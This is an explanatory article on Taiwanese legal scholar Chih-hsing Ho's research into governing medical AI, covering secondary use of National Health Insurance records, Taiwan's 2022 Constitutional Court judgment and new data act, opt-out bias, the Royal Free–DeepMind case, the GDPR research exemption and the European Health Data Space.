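# Chih-hsing Ho on regulating artificial intelligence in medicine and health care

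## Who is Chih-hsing Ho, and what does Ho study about medical AI?

Chih-hsing Ho (何之行) is a legal scholar in Taipei who studies how the law should govern health data and artificial intelligence. Ho is an associate research fellow at the Institute of European and American Studies, part of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy. Medical AI, in Ho's work, is software that learns from large numbers of patient records, scans or gene sequences and then helps doctors diagnose disease, predict how a patient will fare or plan treatment. Both developing and using this software raise legal questions. Developers need data that patients originally provided for their own care. Doctors who follow the software's advice need some way of knowing what it is based on, and a patient who is harmed needs someone to hold responsible.

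Ho studies these questions mostly by comparing Taiwan with the European Union and Britain. Ho (2024), in *Secondary Use of Health Data for Medical AI*, names two obstacles to training medical AI on existing records. One is consent, which takes time to obtain and may be refused by patients. The other is that de-identification (disguising whom the data is about) is weak, since a detailed enough medical record can identify a patient even without a name.

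### Training and public roles

Ho studied law and philosophy at National Taiwan University, according to the Irving T. Ho Foundation's *Chih-hsing Ho*, a short biography. Ho then earned graduate degrees in law at Columbia and Stanford, and a doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2012. After fifteen months at the University of Hong Kong's Centre for Medical Ethics and Law, Ho joined Academia Sinica in April 2014 and has been tenured there since February 2021. Since November 2023 Ho has also led its AI Governance Laboratory, which brings together lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers. The dates come from Academia Sinica's *Chih-hsing Ho* (2016), a staff page last updated in August 2026.

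The public appointments on that page matter because they include committee seats at Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare. An agency of the ministry runs the database of diagnoses, prescriptions and images kept by the country's compulsory National Health Insurance (the NHI database). Ho has sat on the ministry's technology policy advisory committee since September 2023 and was on its digital health steering committee from 2022 to 2024. In 2021 Ho was also a co-investigator on a study of people's control over their own data. Academia Sinica's *Ho, Chih-hsing*, a catalogue of reports and interviews, lists the study as work for the insurance agency.

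Ho also sits on several ethics review boards, which decide whether research on people or their records may go ahead, including those of Academia Sinica (since 2018), Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control (since 2023) and Tri-Service General Hospital (since 2024). *AI與大數據相關案件倫理與審查重點* (Ho, 2025) is a set of training slides on the ethics review of AI and big-data projects, prepared for reviewers at a Tzu Chi hospital. It reproduces an application form on which researchers must declare whether outsiders will use the hospital's records, who will own any resulting intellectual property, and what the project will give back.

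Because of this closeness to the rules, Ho knows how committees handle real applications. But Ho has also worked for the agency whose conduct the 2024 paper examines. In that paper, Ho describes the agency's response to a 2022 Constitutional Court judgment on the database as "proactive", a word readers may want to discount a little given that connection.

Another scholar named Ho, Calvin W. L. Ho, now at Monash University's law school, also writes on medical AI. The Hong Kong centre's publication list, HKU's *Health Technologies*, includes work by both. Four of its entries are by Chih-hsing Ho, all from 2024 and 2025. They cover secondary use, generative AI, the European Health Data Space and the movement of genomic data across borders. Academia Sinica lists Calvin Ho as keynote speaker at a June 2025 workshop on generative AI in which Chih-hsing Ho also took part.

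### From data to algorithm to action

Ho studies the governance of health and genetic data and the governance of algorithms. On the Academia Sinica page, Ho aims to connect the two fields through a "data–algorithms–action" continuum. On this view, law should respond at each stage: when someone gathers data, when a model turns the data into predictions, and when someone acts on a prediction.

For example, a hospital might scan the chest of a patient with a bad cough. Nobody disputes that the hospital needs the image for treatment. But if a copy then reaches a developer, along with many thousands of other images, the law has to settle whether the patient had to agree, whether the patient can still object, and how thoroughly the hospital must hide the patient's identity.

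The developer's model learns from the scans to mark shadows that may be tumours and to give each a probability. If most of the scans came from one kind of patient or one make of scanner, the model may err more often on scans from other patients or machines. It may also be hard to explain a particular probability in terms a doctor can use.

Two years later a doctor in another city looks at a different patient's scan, sees a low score and sends the patient home. If that patient turns out to have cancer, the doctor, the hospital or the developer has to explain the score and answer for the decision.

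These stages depend on each other, which a lawyer who took them one at a time would miss. The patient who supplied the scan and the patient whom the doctor sent home are different people, so the first patient's consent does not protect the second. If many people of one age or region withdraw their scans, the model is trained on fewer scans from people like them and will probably work less well for them. A patient who withdraws a scan after training can stop further use of the image, but the model has already been trained on it.

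In the Chinese version of the staff page, Academia Sinica's *何之行* (2016), Ho is less interested in how existing law applies to a new technology than in how the technology changes the relationships that the law takes for granted, and what should follow when the old legal concepts no longer fit. These concepts include individual rights, the public interest and decision-makers' room for judgement. The last of these matters in a clinic because the law of negligence presumes a doctor who weighs the evidence and then decides, but a model that ranks patients by risk before the doctor sees them has already done some of the weighing.

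So far the continuum is more a research plan than a theory. Ho describes it as a long-term aim and does not attach particular rules to particular stages. It also runs in a straight line from data to action, which leaves out how doctors' decisions become new records that developers can use to train the next model. Still, Ho's work already spans the whole continuum. The abstract of Ho's talk *AI 時代下的資料治理* (on data governance in the age of AI) covers the limits of data protection law, bias in training data, and the "hallucinations" of generative AI, meaning false output that looks plausible.

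### The vocabulary of data protection

Much of the argument at the data stage depends on a few terms and two statutes. The GDPR (General Data Protection Regulation) is the European Union's general law on personal data. It has applied since May 2018 and permits the use of health data only under conditions it lists. The PDPA (Personal Data Protection Act) is Taiwan's counterpart. It has covered all companies and individuals, as well as public agencies, since 2012, and it forbids the use of medical, genetic and health-check data unless one of its exceptions applies.

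Secondary use means using health data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Training a model on the chest scan is secondary use, because the hospital took the scan to treat a patient.

De-identification is any processing that makes it harder to tell whom data is about. In its weaker form, pseudonymisation, a hospital might replace the patient's name on a scan with a code and keep a list that matches codes to names, so anyone with the list can still identify the patient. Data is anonymised only when nobody can identify the person by any means. Pseudonymised data is still personal data under the GDPR, while anonymised data falls outside both the GDPR and the PDPA.

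Ho considers it impractical to get each patient's consent before using their data when a database covers a whole population. Ho regards an opt-out as the essential substitute, which allows the data to be used without asking patients but gives them the right to withdraw it.

Consent is also only one of several legal bases, or grounds on which the law permits someone to use personal data. Ho overstates its role in the 2024 paper by writing that, in places that follow the GDPR, consent "remains a legal requirement for further data processing". Later in the same paper, Ho describes further use for scientific research or public-interest tasks as an alternative to explicit consent.

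Ho is firmer about a related mistake in the 2025 slides, telling reviewers that pseudonymisation and anonymisation are "just safeguards" and do not supply a legal basis. A hospital that may not share a scan does not gain permission by removing the patient's name. Anonymised data needs no legal basis, because the law does not cover it, but Ho's point makes sense for the step before. Whoever anonymises a scan has to process it while it is still identifiable, and needs a legal basis to do so.

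Officials and researchers in Taiwan use several Chinese terms that all suggest the removal of identity, which causes confusion, so Ho sorts them for the reviewers. Ho matches the common term for "de-identified" (去識別) with pseudonymisation. Ho matches "de-linked" (去連結), which Taiwan's Human Subjects Research Act reserves for material that nobody can ever again match to a person, with anonymisation. American health privacy law has a cruder but clearer test, under which data no longer counts as personal once 18 listed identifiers are removed. In Ho's account, Taiwan has no comparably clear standard, so hospitals and companies have to guess when a record stops being personal data. As a stopgap, Ho suggests that projects carry out a privacy impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people in the data, and go before a data access committee.

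### From biobanks to emotional AI

Ho came to medical AI from research on biobanks, which are collections of human biological material linked through genetic information. Ho's LSE thesis, *Socio-Legal Perspectives on Biobanking* (2012), draws on interviews in Taiwan to study the country's effort to build a national biobank, and gives equal weight to political economy and law. Ho argues that the state had changed "from a steward to an investor", treating its population's genes as a resource in global competition, and that the project's ethical safeguards may have failed to challenge this. One chapter covers consent, including whether Taiwan's Indigenous peoples should give or refuse it as groups. Another covers privacy, property in human tissue, and what donors should get in return. Ho also lists the National Health Insurance (NHI) database among the conditions that made a biobank feasible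 in Taiwan.

Much of Ho's later work is already present in the thesis. The thesis has a section on "the politics of trust", and in 2024 Ho still holds that a health database depends on people's willingness to stay in it, which legislation alone cannot produce. Ho also asks in the thesis how donors might share in profits and power, and the 2025 slides include a proposal that partnerships between hospitals and companies return some of their profits to the public health system. In 2014 Ho gave a lecture on biobanks as a dialogue between "global norms and local forms". The same words appear in the AI Governance Laboratory's *About Us*, where the laboratory promises to bring Taiwan's language and circumstances into debates that Europe and America dominate. The laboratory also doubts that the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by level of risk, deals well with unequal power over large language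 models.

Ho's recorded work on AI begins around 2018. That year the Taiwanese magazine *CommonWealth* interviewed Ho under a headline about why Taiwan was still a beggar sitting on its data when Britain had turned health records into an AI gold mine. Editors usually write headlines, and Ho's own papers are far more guarded. In May 2019, Ho and Liao presented *AI 個資爭議在英國與歐盟之經驗*, a conference paper on the dispute over a London hospital's transfer of patient records to Google DeepMind (Ho and Liao, 2019). The journal version came out under the same title fourteen months later (Ho and Liao, 2020).

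Ho also studied Britain with the legal scholar Janos Meszaros. In *Building trust and transparency?* Meszaros and Ho criticised England's opt-out for health data, partly because the authorities could ignore it for data they called "anonymised", a word they used inconsistently. Meszaros, Ho and Corrales Compagnucci (2024) discuss the same system and the DeepMind deal in *Nudging Consent & the New Opt-Out System*. In *AI Research and Data Protection*, Meszaros and Ho (2021) examined the GDPR and whether the same rules can work for both commercial and academic research. Meanwhile, Ho ran a one-year project on the GDPR's disputed right to an explanation of automated decisions and wrote it up in a report, *由歐盟GDPR解釋權之困境探討人工智慧之正當法律程序* (Ho, 2022).

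From 2023 to 2025 Ho held a grant from Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council to study the secondary use of health data in the EU. This led to *歐盟健康資料空間（EHDS）之立法初探* (Ho 2025), a first analysis of the European Health Data Space, the EU's new regulation on access to health records. A second grant, for 2024 and 2025, funded work on generative AI and led to *生成式AI於醫療領域之應用* (Ho 2024), on the uses of that technology in medicine. Ho's current project, which runs from August 2025 to July 2028, concerns trustworthy "emotional AI", meaning systems that detect or respond to human feelings. Ho also directs a programme on an older interest, the governance of genetic data, that runs until the end of 2027.

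Ho's main texts on data are free to read in full, but much less of the work on explanation and liability is publicly available. Ho chose to make the 2024 paper open access after publication, according to Ho's correction notice (2024). The free preview of the generative AI article covers the abstract and introduction, where Ho identifies explanation and liability as problems and promises recommendations. Only a catalogue entry is available for the report on the right to explanation.

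| Text | Subject | Open to any reader |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, thesis (2012) | Biobanks in Taiwan | Full text |
| Ho, secondary use paper (2024) | Health data in Taiwan and the EU | Full text |
| Meszaros and colleagues (2024) | England's opt-out and DeepMind | Full text |
| Ho, training slides (2025) | Ethics review of AI projects | Full slides |
| *Building trust and transparency?* | England's opt-out | Abstract |
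| Ho, generative AI article (2024) | Generative AI in medicine | Abstract and introduction |
| Ho, EHDS article (2025) | Secondary use under the EHDS | Abstract and opening pages |
| Ho and Liao (2020) | The DeepMind dispute | Catalogue entry |
| Meszaros and Ho (2021) | Commercial and academic research under the GDPR | Catalogue entry |
| Ho, project report (2022) | Right to explanation | Catalogue entry |

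## Can Taiwan's health insurance records be used to train medical AI without consent?

Taiwanese law now lets universities and hospitals use National Health Insurance records for research without asking each patient, and training a medical AI can count as research. Patients may opt out, and nobody may apply for the records for commercial profit. Officials drafted these rules, which took effect in August 2026, because the Constitutional Court had found the old arrangements unconstitutional. Ho's argument in the 2024 paper on secondary use, published while officials were still drafting the rules, starts from that judgment.

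### From insurance claims to the Constitutional Court

Taiwan made health insurance compulsory in 1995, and by 2014 more than 99.9% of the population had enrolled, according to the Taipei Times (2022). Hospitals and clinics send the National Health Insurance Administration (NHIA) details of the care they want it to pay for. In 1998 the NHIA commissioned a research database of these records, and outside researchers gained access in 2000. 陳 and 蔡 (2024), writing for National Taiwan University Hospital's ethics centre, add that a government centre founded in 2008 combined the insurance records with others, such as the cancer registry and death statistics. The NHIA says the data have led to more than 9,000 research papers.

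The insurer had not asked patients about any of this. In 2012 the Taiwan Association for Human Rights and two other groups wrote to it demanding that it stop passing people's data to third parties. The insurer refused, citing its security measures and the benefit to national welfare. Seven campaigners sued and finally lost in the Supreme Administrative Court in 2017. In their petition to the Constitutional Court that December, they objected that the law let agencies reuse sensitive data on a huge scale without weighing how important each use was, and that people had almost no control over their data once the insurer had collected it.

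In Judgment No. 13, issued on 12 August 2022, the court upheld the research exception in Article 6 of the PDPA. The exception allows public agencies and academic institutions to use medical data for statistics or research that is necessary for medicine, public health or crime prevention, as long as the data does not identify a specific person. But the court found two gaps in the law on insurance data unconstitutional. The National Health Insurance Act did not set out who could store and share the records, for what purposes or under what supervision, and no law gave people a way to stop secondary use of their data.

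The court also criticised the lack of an independent data protection supervisor. In the 2024 paper, Ho describes this gap as unconstitutional too. In the 2025 slides, Ho writes more exactly that it raised a risk of unconstitutionality, which is also how 蔡慧瑩 of the health ministry's statistics department describes it.

The court let the research continue but gave the authorities three years to change the law. If they missed the deadline, people could demand directly that the insurer stop sharing their data. The legislature missed it, so the insurer began taking opt-outs under interim guidelines on 12 August 2025, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Legislators passed the National Health Insurance Data Management Act on 2 December 2025. It came into force on 10 August 2026, according to 東森美洲電視's television news report *健保新法上路！違規最高罰1千萬 一情況恐關10年* (2026).

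### Why removing names is not enough

Ho accepts the court's view that researchers may use pseudonymised data in the public interest. But the court required an opt-out, which fits Ho's view that de-identification is only a safeguard. A patient whose name has been removed from a record still does not know who is using the record or why. Ho thinks this matters more now that companies take part in the research.

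Weng Yi-hung, a law professor at Shih Hsin University, criticises the court more directly in *健保資料庫案後的健康資料再利用法制* (2025). Weng objects to the court's reasoning that de-identification greatly reduces the harm to privacy, arguing that it guarantees security but not privacy. For example, researchers might find in coded records that a gene variant common in one community raises the risk of a disease, and employers might then avoid people from that community. The patients would be worse off because of how others used their data, even though nobody had learned their names.

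Ho's complaint about Taiwan's unclear line between pseudonymised and anonymised data also applies to Article 6. Weng reports that the court read "cannot identify" in Article 6 as covering whatever falls between data that names the person outright and data that nobody could ever trace. Data can therefore qualify for the exception and still be personal data. Ho writes that organisations often use such data as if it were anonymous, and patients lose their say over it. The new Act helps by defining pseudonymisation much as the GDPR does, but it does not define anonymised data, so part of Ho's complaint still stands.

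Ho's statement that pseudonymised data is still personal data under the GDPR now needs a qualification. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. An EU agency that deals with failing banks had sent coded comments from shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte and kept the key. The comments were still personal data for the agency. For a recipient without the key, such data is personal if the recipient has another means of identifying people that it is reasonably likely to use.

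The ruling does not bind Taiwan, but it is influential there because Taiwan modelled the PDPA on European law. It changes little for the insurance database. The insurer can link coded records back to patients, so sharing them means handling personal data. A university could argue that the same records are anonymous to it, but this would be hard to show for detailed records of a whole population. Weng cites the Goldacre Review, a British government-commissioned report on health data, which found that pseudonymised records as detailed as the NHS's are very easy to re-identify. The risk grows as a dataset covers more people in more detail.

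Genomic data makes the problem worse. Ho asks whether anyone can adequately anonymise it, since the detail that makes a genome useful to researchers also makes it unique to one person, but leaves the question open. According to the insurer's 2025–2026 annual report, the scheme has paid for next-generation sequencing, which reads many genes at once, since 1 May 2024. It already collects the results and expects to cover about 20,000 patients a year across 12 types of cancer. These tests read selected genes rather than whole genomes, so the results probably identify people less easily. But an inherited variant also reveals something about a patient's parents, siblings and children, who cannot opt out of the patient's test.

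### A university and a company ask for scans

Suppose a university and a company want 100,000 chest scans from the insurance database to train a model that finds lung tumours. Under Article 6 of the PDPA, scans are medical data, so the partners need an exception. The university can use the research exception if it needs the scans and the insurer has coded them. But that exception covers public agencies and academic research institutions, and the company is neither. In the slides, Ho puts question marks beside the word for industry and the standard for de-identification, but answers neither question. As the exception is worded, the company could not use it in its own name, and it is uncertain whether the company could use it through the university.

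The Ministry of Justice had opened another route in a letter of September 2018. The insurer was planning a store of medical images for AI and wanted to offer de-identified images to outsiders. According to the summary of the ministry's advice reproduced in Ho's slides, if the insurer met one of the exceptions in Article 6, it could de-identify the images on the same legal ground it had used to collect them. If the images were then no longer personal data, the PDPA would not apply to outsiders' use of them, and the company could receive them too.

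The difficulty is the second "if". On the court's later reading of Article 6, the insurer could disguise the scans well enough for research while leaving them traceable. The scans would then still be personal data, and giving them to the company would need its own legal basis. Ho warns ethics reviewers against assuming that data disguised in this way are no longer personal, and the letter's reasoning makes that mistake easy to make.

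The new Act is clearer. Under the Ministry of Health and Welfare's *National Health Insurance Data Management Act* (2025), only these bodies may apply for the records:

- government agencies and public corporations
- medical institutions
- academic research institutions and universities in Taiwan
- universities, legal persons or institutions that a government agency has commissioned

The university would therefore apply, and a committee would review its project plan. If it approved the plan, researchers would work on the scans in a secure setting chosen by the authorities, and their results could not contain anything that identifies a patient. The company could not apply as an ordinary business, and no applicant may seek the data for commercial profit. But if the results brought industrial benefits within 15 years of the application, the university would have to pay a share into the National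 Health Insurance Fund.

They did not settle whether the trained model may leave the secure setting. The insurer, 健保署, tells the public in its *全民健康保險資料管理條例 QA* (2025) that researchers may take out only aggregate data or statistical results. A model does not fit easily into either category, and some models memorise parts of their training data. Researchers outside government must destroy insurance data they obtained before the Act took effect, but the Act has no rule for models they had already trained on that data.

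If the scans came from a hospital's own archive, the new Act would not apply, and the partners would again face Article 6 and Ho's two question marks. At a hearing in September 2026, the legislator Wang Cheng-hsu argued that the rules for research on hospital records, cancer registries, screening data and causes of death still needed clarifying (蕃新聞, 2026). Developers often need such data because a scan is of little use for training a model unless someone has recorded whether the patient turned out to have cancer.

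### Who leaves the database

A patient can opt out at one of the insurer's offices or through its phone app, and can later change their mind. Opting out does not affect insurance benefits. The insurer said in its August 2025 questions and answers that it planned to let people withdraw medical images separately from claims, test results, care plans and enrolment data, so a patient could keep scans out of AI research and leave the rest in.

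The opt-out has limits. It does not undo earlier uses, and the insurer still sends a pseudonymised copy of the record to the health ministry. The authorities may also override it in two situations:

- Government agencies and public corporations may have the data when they need it for their statutory duties, and so may judicial and supervisory authorities.
- Government agencies may have it when this is necessary to prevent imminent danger to someone's life, body or property, if they publicly announce the purpose.

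The exception for statutory duties is broad because it doesn't require the duty to be important. But Taiwan's opt-out covers pseudonymised records, the form in which researchers normally receive them, so it avoids the loophole that Meszaros and Ho criticised in England.

Ho wants few people to opt out, because withdrawals make the database less complete. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 people have a disease. If 20% of the ill and 5% of the healthy opt out, 80 ill and 855 healthy people remain. The disease then appears to affect 8.6% of people (80 out of 935) instead of 10%. A model trained on these records would probably underestimate the risk.

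The distortion arises because ill people leave at a higher rate. If 6.5% of each group had left, the database would have shrunk by the same amount, but the apparent rate would have stayed at 10%. Researchers can correct for uneven withdrawal if they know who left, but this is harder when the missing patients differ in ways nobody recorded. A low opt-out rate limits the distortion. If only ten people left and all of them were ill, the apparent rate would be 9.1%.

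Opt-outs can bias the data, but even a full database could be inaccurate or biased. At a hospital workshop in December 2024, the vice-superintendent of National Taiwan University Hospital noted that some insurance data comes from payment claims and may be inaccurate. He also warned that biased sources could make AI output unreliable (National Taiwan University Hospital ethics centre, 2025).

### Trust and the law

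Ho cites England's care.data programme as evidence that legislation alone will not keep people in a database. The programme was meant to combine patients' records in one national collection. NHS England explained its purpose badly, more than one million people opted out, and the programme closed in 2016 after years of controversy.

The case supports Ho, but it does not show that opt-outs had ruined the data, since one million people were only about 2% of England's population. The programme seems more likely to have failed because it had lost public and political support. One case also cannot separate the effects of mistrust from those of bad rules, since a clearer law might have prevented some of the mistrust. Weng draws on the same episode and a later English failure, but treats trust as something the law should help create. Weng would give organisations heavier legal duties where the risk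 to patients is greater, with strong supervision and better public communication. This gives legislators more specific guidance than Ho's general call for openness and engagement.

A low opt-out rate is also a poor measure of trust. When the new Act took effect, the authorities stopped accepting new research applications for 30 days. Under the Act, anyone who did not opt out in that time counts as having consented, even if they have never heard of the database, although they can still opt out later. In December 2025 the Taipei Times criticised the assumption that people take part unless they act. Ho more candidly describes the opt-out as a substitute for consent. This description also fits the PDPA better, since the PDPA requires written consent to the use of medical data. The legal basis is better understood as the new Act itself rather than consent.

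It is hard to tell whether Ho's worry about people opting out has come true, because neither the insurer's questions and answers nor the television report on the Act's start gives a figure. The day before the Act took effect, Chou (2026) explained the opt-out procedure at an open-source software conference, in *How to opt-out secondary use of National Health Insurance Data*. This suggests that campaigners, at least, did not think everyone already knew about it.

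In the Taiwan Association for Human Rights' *Constitutional Court Rules on National Health Insurance Case*, the groups behind the lawsuit welcome the right to opt out as a last resort but object that the court left the PDPA's research exception in place. They want the government to seek active consent, assess the risks before large-scale reuse and set up independent oversight. Their best argument is that the insurance is compulsory, so patients can't refuse to have a record the way they can delete a private app they distrust.

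Ho replies that asking everyone for consent is impractical. That argument was more convincing when asking would have meant sending millions of letters. The insurer already takes opt-outs through its app and could ask for consent the same way. The stronger objection to asking is that many people would never answer, and those who did might differ from the rest in age, health or income. Requiring active consent could therefore bias the data far more than an opt-out does.

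Some researchers share Ho's concern with trust. The lawyer Liu Han-hsi wrote a brief for Taiwan's public health association asking the Constitutional Court to balance use of the database against privacy. In *Applying Digital Constitutionalism and Digital Trust*, Liu argues that individual control over data is difficult in practice, and that legislators should build trust through transparency, accountability and shared benefits. The new Act partly does this by requiring the authorities to publish lists of approved projects and reports on their results. Patients can therefore learn some of what Ho wants them to know about who uses their data and why.

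Independent oversight has been slower to develop. The new Act creates an advisory council with seats for human rights and patient groups, but the health ministry, which is one of the bodies that share the data, appoints its members. Legislators amended the PDPA in May 2023 to provide for a separate Personal Data Protection Commission. At the hearing in September 2026, more than four years after the judgment, it was still the commission's preparatory office that submitted an opinion.

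## What rules should apply when companies use patient data to build AI?

Ho would let companies use patient records to develop medical AI, provided that the public knows about it, has some control and benefits in return. Taiwan's new Act mostly avoids the issue by barring companies from applying for insurance records. The European Union will let companies apply for health records held across the EU from March 2029, under a permit system that Ho began writing about while it was still a proposal.

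### The Royal Free and DeepMind

Ho's main example of a partnership gone wrong is the one between the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, and DeepMind, Google's AI company. In September 2015 the Royal Free agreed to share patient records with DeepMind, which was building a phone app called Streams. DeepMind received 1.6 million identifiable records going back five years. According to Ho's 2025 slides, the partners did not ask for patients' consent, and they did not consult the Health Research Authority or Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

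In July 2017 the ICO found that the trust had broken data protection law. Ho writes that the trust shared too much data, carried out no privacy impact assessment and went beyond what patients could reasonably expect. Ho also lists the lack of explicit consent, although British law already recognised other grounds for using health data. The finding was against the trust because it was the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. DeepMind wanted the data and probably understood the technology better, but it faced no finding because it was the processor, which acts on the controller's instructions. The ICO did not fine the trust, but made it promise to comply, complete a privacy assessment and commission an outside audit. The ICO was satisfied two years later.

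Streams, which Ho discusses in work about AI, did not use machine learning. It applied a fixed NHS formula that compares a patient's blood test with earlier results and warns staff of a possible sudden loss of kidney function. This makes the case less useful as a guide to training data. Streams needed patients' names because staff can act on a warning only if they know which patient it concerns, whereas a developer training a model to find tumours on chest scans can use images labelled with codes instead of names. The case is better evidence that a hospital can hand over far more data than a project needs when nobody outside the partnership checks the plan first.

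### What a partnership should give back

In the slides, Ho proposes that public hospitals and companies in partnerships state the public benefit, distribute the gains fairly and be transparent. The health service could co-own the product or receive some of the profits. Ho suggests, more tentatively, that the partners could set up a joint body to guide data sharing.

A share of profits is worth nothing if the product never makes a profit, and whether it does may depend on the company's accounting. Co-ownership could let a hospital keep using a tool after the company loses interest, provided the contract also covers the code and its maintenance. Google announced in 2021 that it was withdrawing Streams, so co-ownership might well have been more valuable to the Royal Free than a share of profits.

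Neither would have made the 2015 transfer lawful, since paying for data does not create a legal basis for using it. A joint governance body comes closer to addressing the actual fault, because it could have asked why a kidney alert needed so many records. But both partners wanted the project to go ahead. Unless such a body includes patients or outsiders who can refuse a transfer, it may just approve what the partners have already agreed.

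Ho is more specific about transparency in the 2024 paper on secondary use. There Ho takes a list of disclosures from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international body that writes standards for sharing genetic and health data. Patients should be able to find out:

- why an organisation collects and shares the data, which third parties and countries receive it, and on what terms
- how long it will be stored, how identifiable people remain, and the limits of any promise of anonymity
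- whether companies are involved, and who claims ownership of the results
- who supervises later uses, whether patients will hear about findings, and how they can withdraw

The guidelines supplement the law and are not binding on their own, but Ho notes that partners can write the guidelines' principles into data access agreements. The item on later uses matters most for AI, because a company can keep using a model long after the project that produced it has ended.

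### When is a company's project scientific research?

Under the GDPR's research exemption, researchers may reuse personal data for science without new consent and can sometimes refuse requests to erase it, if they apply safeguards such as de-identification. The exemption is valuable to companies, so the definition of research matters a great deal. Mészáros and Ho (2018), in *Big Data and Scientific Research*, pointed out that the GDPR doesn't make clear what counts as research, how much public interest a project needs, or how thoroughly researchers must de-identify the data.

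*The future regulation of artificial intelligence systems in healthcare services* (Meszaros, Minari and Huys, 2022) explains that the GDPR describes research broadly, including privately funded work, but only in a recital, an explanatory passage that is not legally binding. Member states can therefore differ on what counts as research. The EU's data protection supervisor had warned that a company might read the research exemption as permission to keep personal data indefinitely.

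Meszaros and Ho asked in 2021 whether commercial and academic research can share the same rules, but Academia Sinica's catalogue has no abstract giving their answer. The nearest freely available text is a set of slides by Meszaros and Corrales Compagnucci (2019), *The Interaction Between the GDPR Research Exemption and the Development of AI*. They imagine Google receiving health data from a government to build a medical app. Google delivers the app, then uses the results and the pseudonymised data to develop a smart watch and aim new services at people it can easily identify. They also asked every data protection authority in the EU how it interpreted the GDPR's research exemption, and none had a clear answer. They wanted an EU definition of research, stricter oversight of AI research modelled on that of medical research, and a rule that data used in the public interest must not lead to products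 that harm the rights of the people it came from.

Academia Sinica lists a 2019 paper by Meszaros and Ho with the same title, in press at the journal that later published the 2021 article. The slides may therefore reflect an early stage of their joint argument, but Ho is not an author of the slides, so the proposals in them should not be credited to Ho.

Quinn (2021), in *Research under the GDPR*, compares the legal grounds open to companies and public institutions. Companies can in theory rely on public interest or scientific research, but they find these grounds harder to use in practice. They can instead rely on their "legitimate interests", which public institutions generally cannot do. Large firms also hold huge stores of data about their own customers, while universities often have to negotiate for data. Quinn concludes that neither side has a definitive advantage.

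That conclusion probably makes companies' legal position on patient records look stronger than it is. Legitimate interests alone cannot justify using health data, because the GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data require a second legal ground. Hospitals also hold most of the scans, and companies building medical AI typically partner with a hospital or university. The hard question is what the company may do with the results afterwards. A similar question arises under the separate research exemption in the EU's AI Act. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* raises the question of whether a model built only for research loses its exemption retroactively once somebody finds a commercial use for it.

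On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would define scientific research in the binding text of the GDPR. Wyber notes in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026) that this definition could also influence copyright and research law. The Council, which represents the member states, dropped the definition from its first draft, and the digital rights network EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

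The Council of the EU's presidency then revived the definition in a different form, proposing to define research by its independence, contribution to the public interest and to knowledge, systematic and ethical method, and verifiable results. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They must still negotiate with the European Parliament, so the old recital remains the only definition for now. In November, Science Europe, an association of research organisations, welcomed the Council's progress but asked for further amendments. In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, the association argues for defining research by its nature and methods, regardless of what it contributes to innovation.

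Regulators have become more willing to accept commercial work as scientific research. In 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor saw a project's aim of increasing society's knowledge and wellbeing, instead of mainly serving private interests, as a sign of genuine research. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, adopted draft guidelines with six factors for recognising research. Ravia and Hammer (2026) summarise them in *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research*. McCann FitzGerald's *What counts as ‘scientific research’ under the GDPR?* says the board does not go as far as the 2020 position and expressly accepts commercial research. Meta still objected that the draft puts data protection above scientific freedom. Britain has gone further, with a statutory definition that covers both commercial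 and non-commercial research, according to DAC Beachcroft's *Technology and data*.

Judging a project by how researchers conduct it seems better than judging it by who pays them. A company's published study has a stronger claim to the exemption than a hospital's secret model that no one can verify. But a test applied at the start of a project cannot resolve the smart watch case, because the medical app might pass every factor and the trouble comes later. So the law also needs to limit what companies may do with the data and the trained model.

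### Does reuse require consent?

The GDPR allows data to be reused on grounds other than consent. Ho lists these grounds in the 2024 paper but wrongly claims in the same paper that reuse requires consent. Donnelly and McDonagh (2019), in *Health Research, Consent and the GDPR Exemption*, describe a limited exemption for health research from the duty to obtain consent.

A hospital that wants to reuse chest scans must meet two legal requirements. First, it must show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Ho's slides list the factors: the link between the two purposes, the setting in which the hospital collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for patients, and the safeguards in place. These factors would serve no purpose if every reuse required consent, so some reuse must be allowed without it. The GDPR also treats research as compatible in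 principle, as IAPP's *How GDPR changes the rules for research* explains. The Commission's 2025 proposal would confirm this, according to William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*.

The second hurdle is the general ban on processing health data. Explicit consent lifts the ban, but so can laws that allow processing for substantial public interest, public health or scientific research. Ho cites these exceptions when describing the legal foundation of the European Health Data Space.

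Ho's claim fits some individual countries better than it fits the GDPR in general. The GDPR lets member states add conditions for health data, and Ireland, for example, made explicit consent a standard safeguard in health research, with a procedure for exceptions. Ethics committees may also require consent to take part in a study even when data protection law does not. But the claim could lead a Taiwanese reader to think that Europe generally requires patients' consent first, when the EU's newest law on health data relies on an opt-out.

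### How the European Health Data Space will work

Ho (2025), in *The European Health Data Space*, presents the regulation (EHDS) as a response to the GDPR's limits on using data for new purposes, and as a way to strengthen the public value of health data. Ho writes that the EU implemented it in March 2025. The regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025, but most of its rules on secondary use apply only from 26 March 2029, or from 26 March 2031 for some kinds of data, including genomic and clinical trial data.

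Ho's 2024 paper describes the 2022 proposal, so its article numbers no longer match the law.

| Subject | 2022 proposal | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Article 33 | Article 51 |
| Permitted purposes | Article 34 | Article 53 |
| Banned purposes | Article 35 | Article 54 |
| Form of the data | Article 44 | Article 66 |
| Application | Article 45 | Article 67 |
| Permit | Article 46 | Article 68 |
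| Secure environment | Article 50 | Article 73 |
| Publication of results | Article 46 | Article 61 |
| Opt-out | None | Article 71 |

Suppose the company that wanted 100,000 chest scans to train a tumour model sought them from European hospitals. It could apply in its own name to a health data access body, the public authority that grants permits. It would have to explain the purpose, the data needed and the safeguards.

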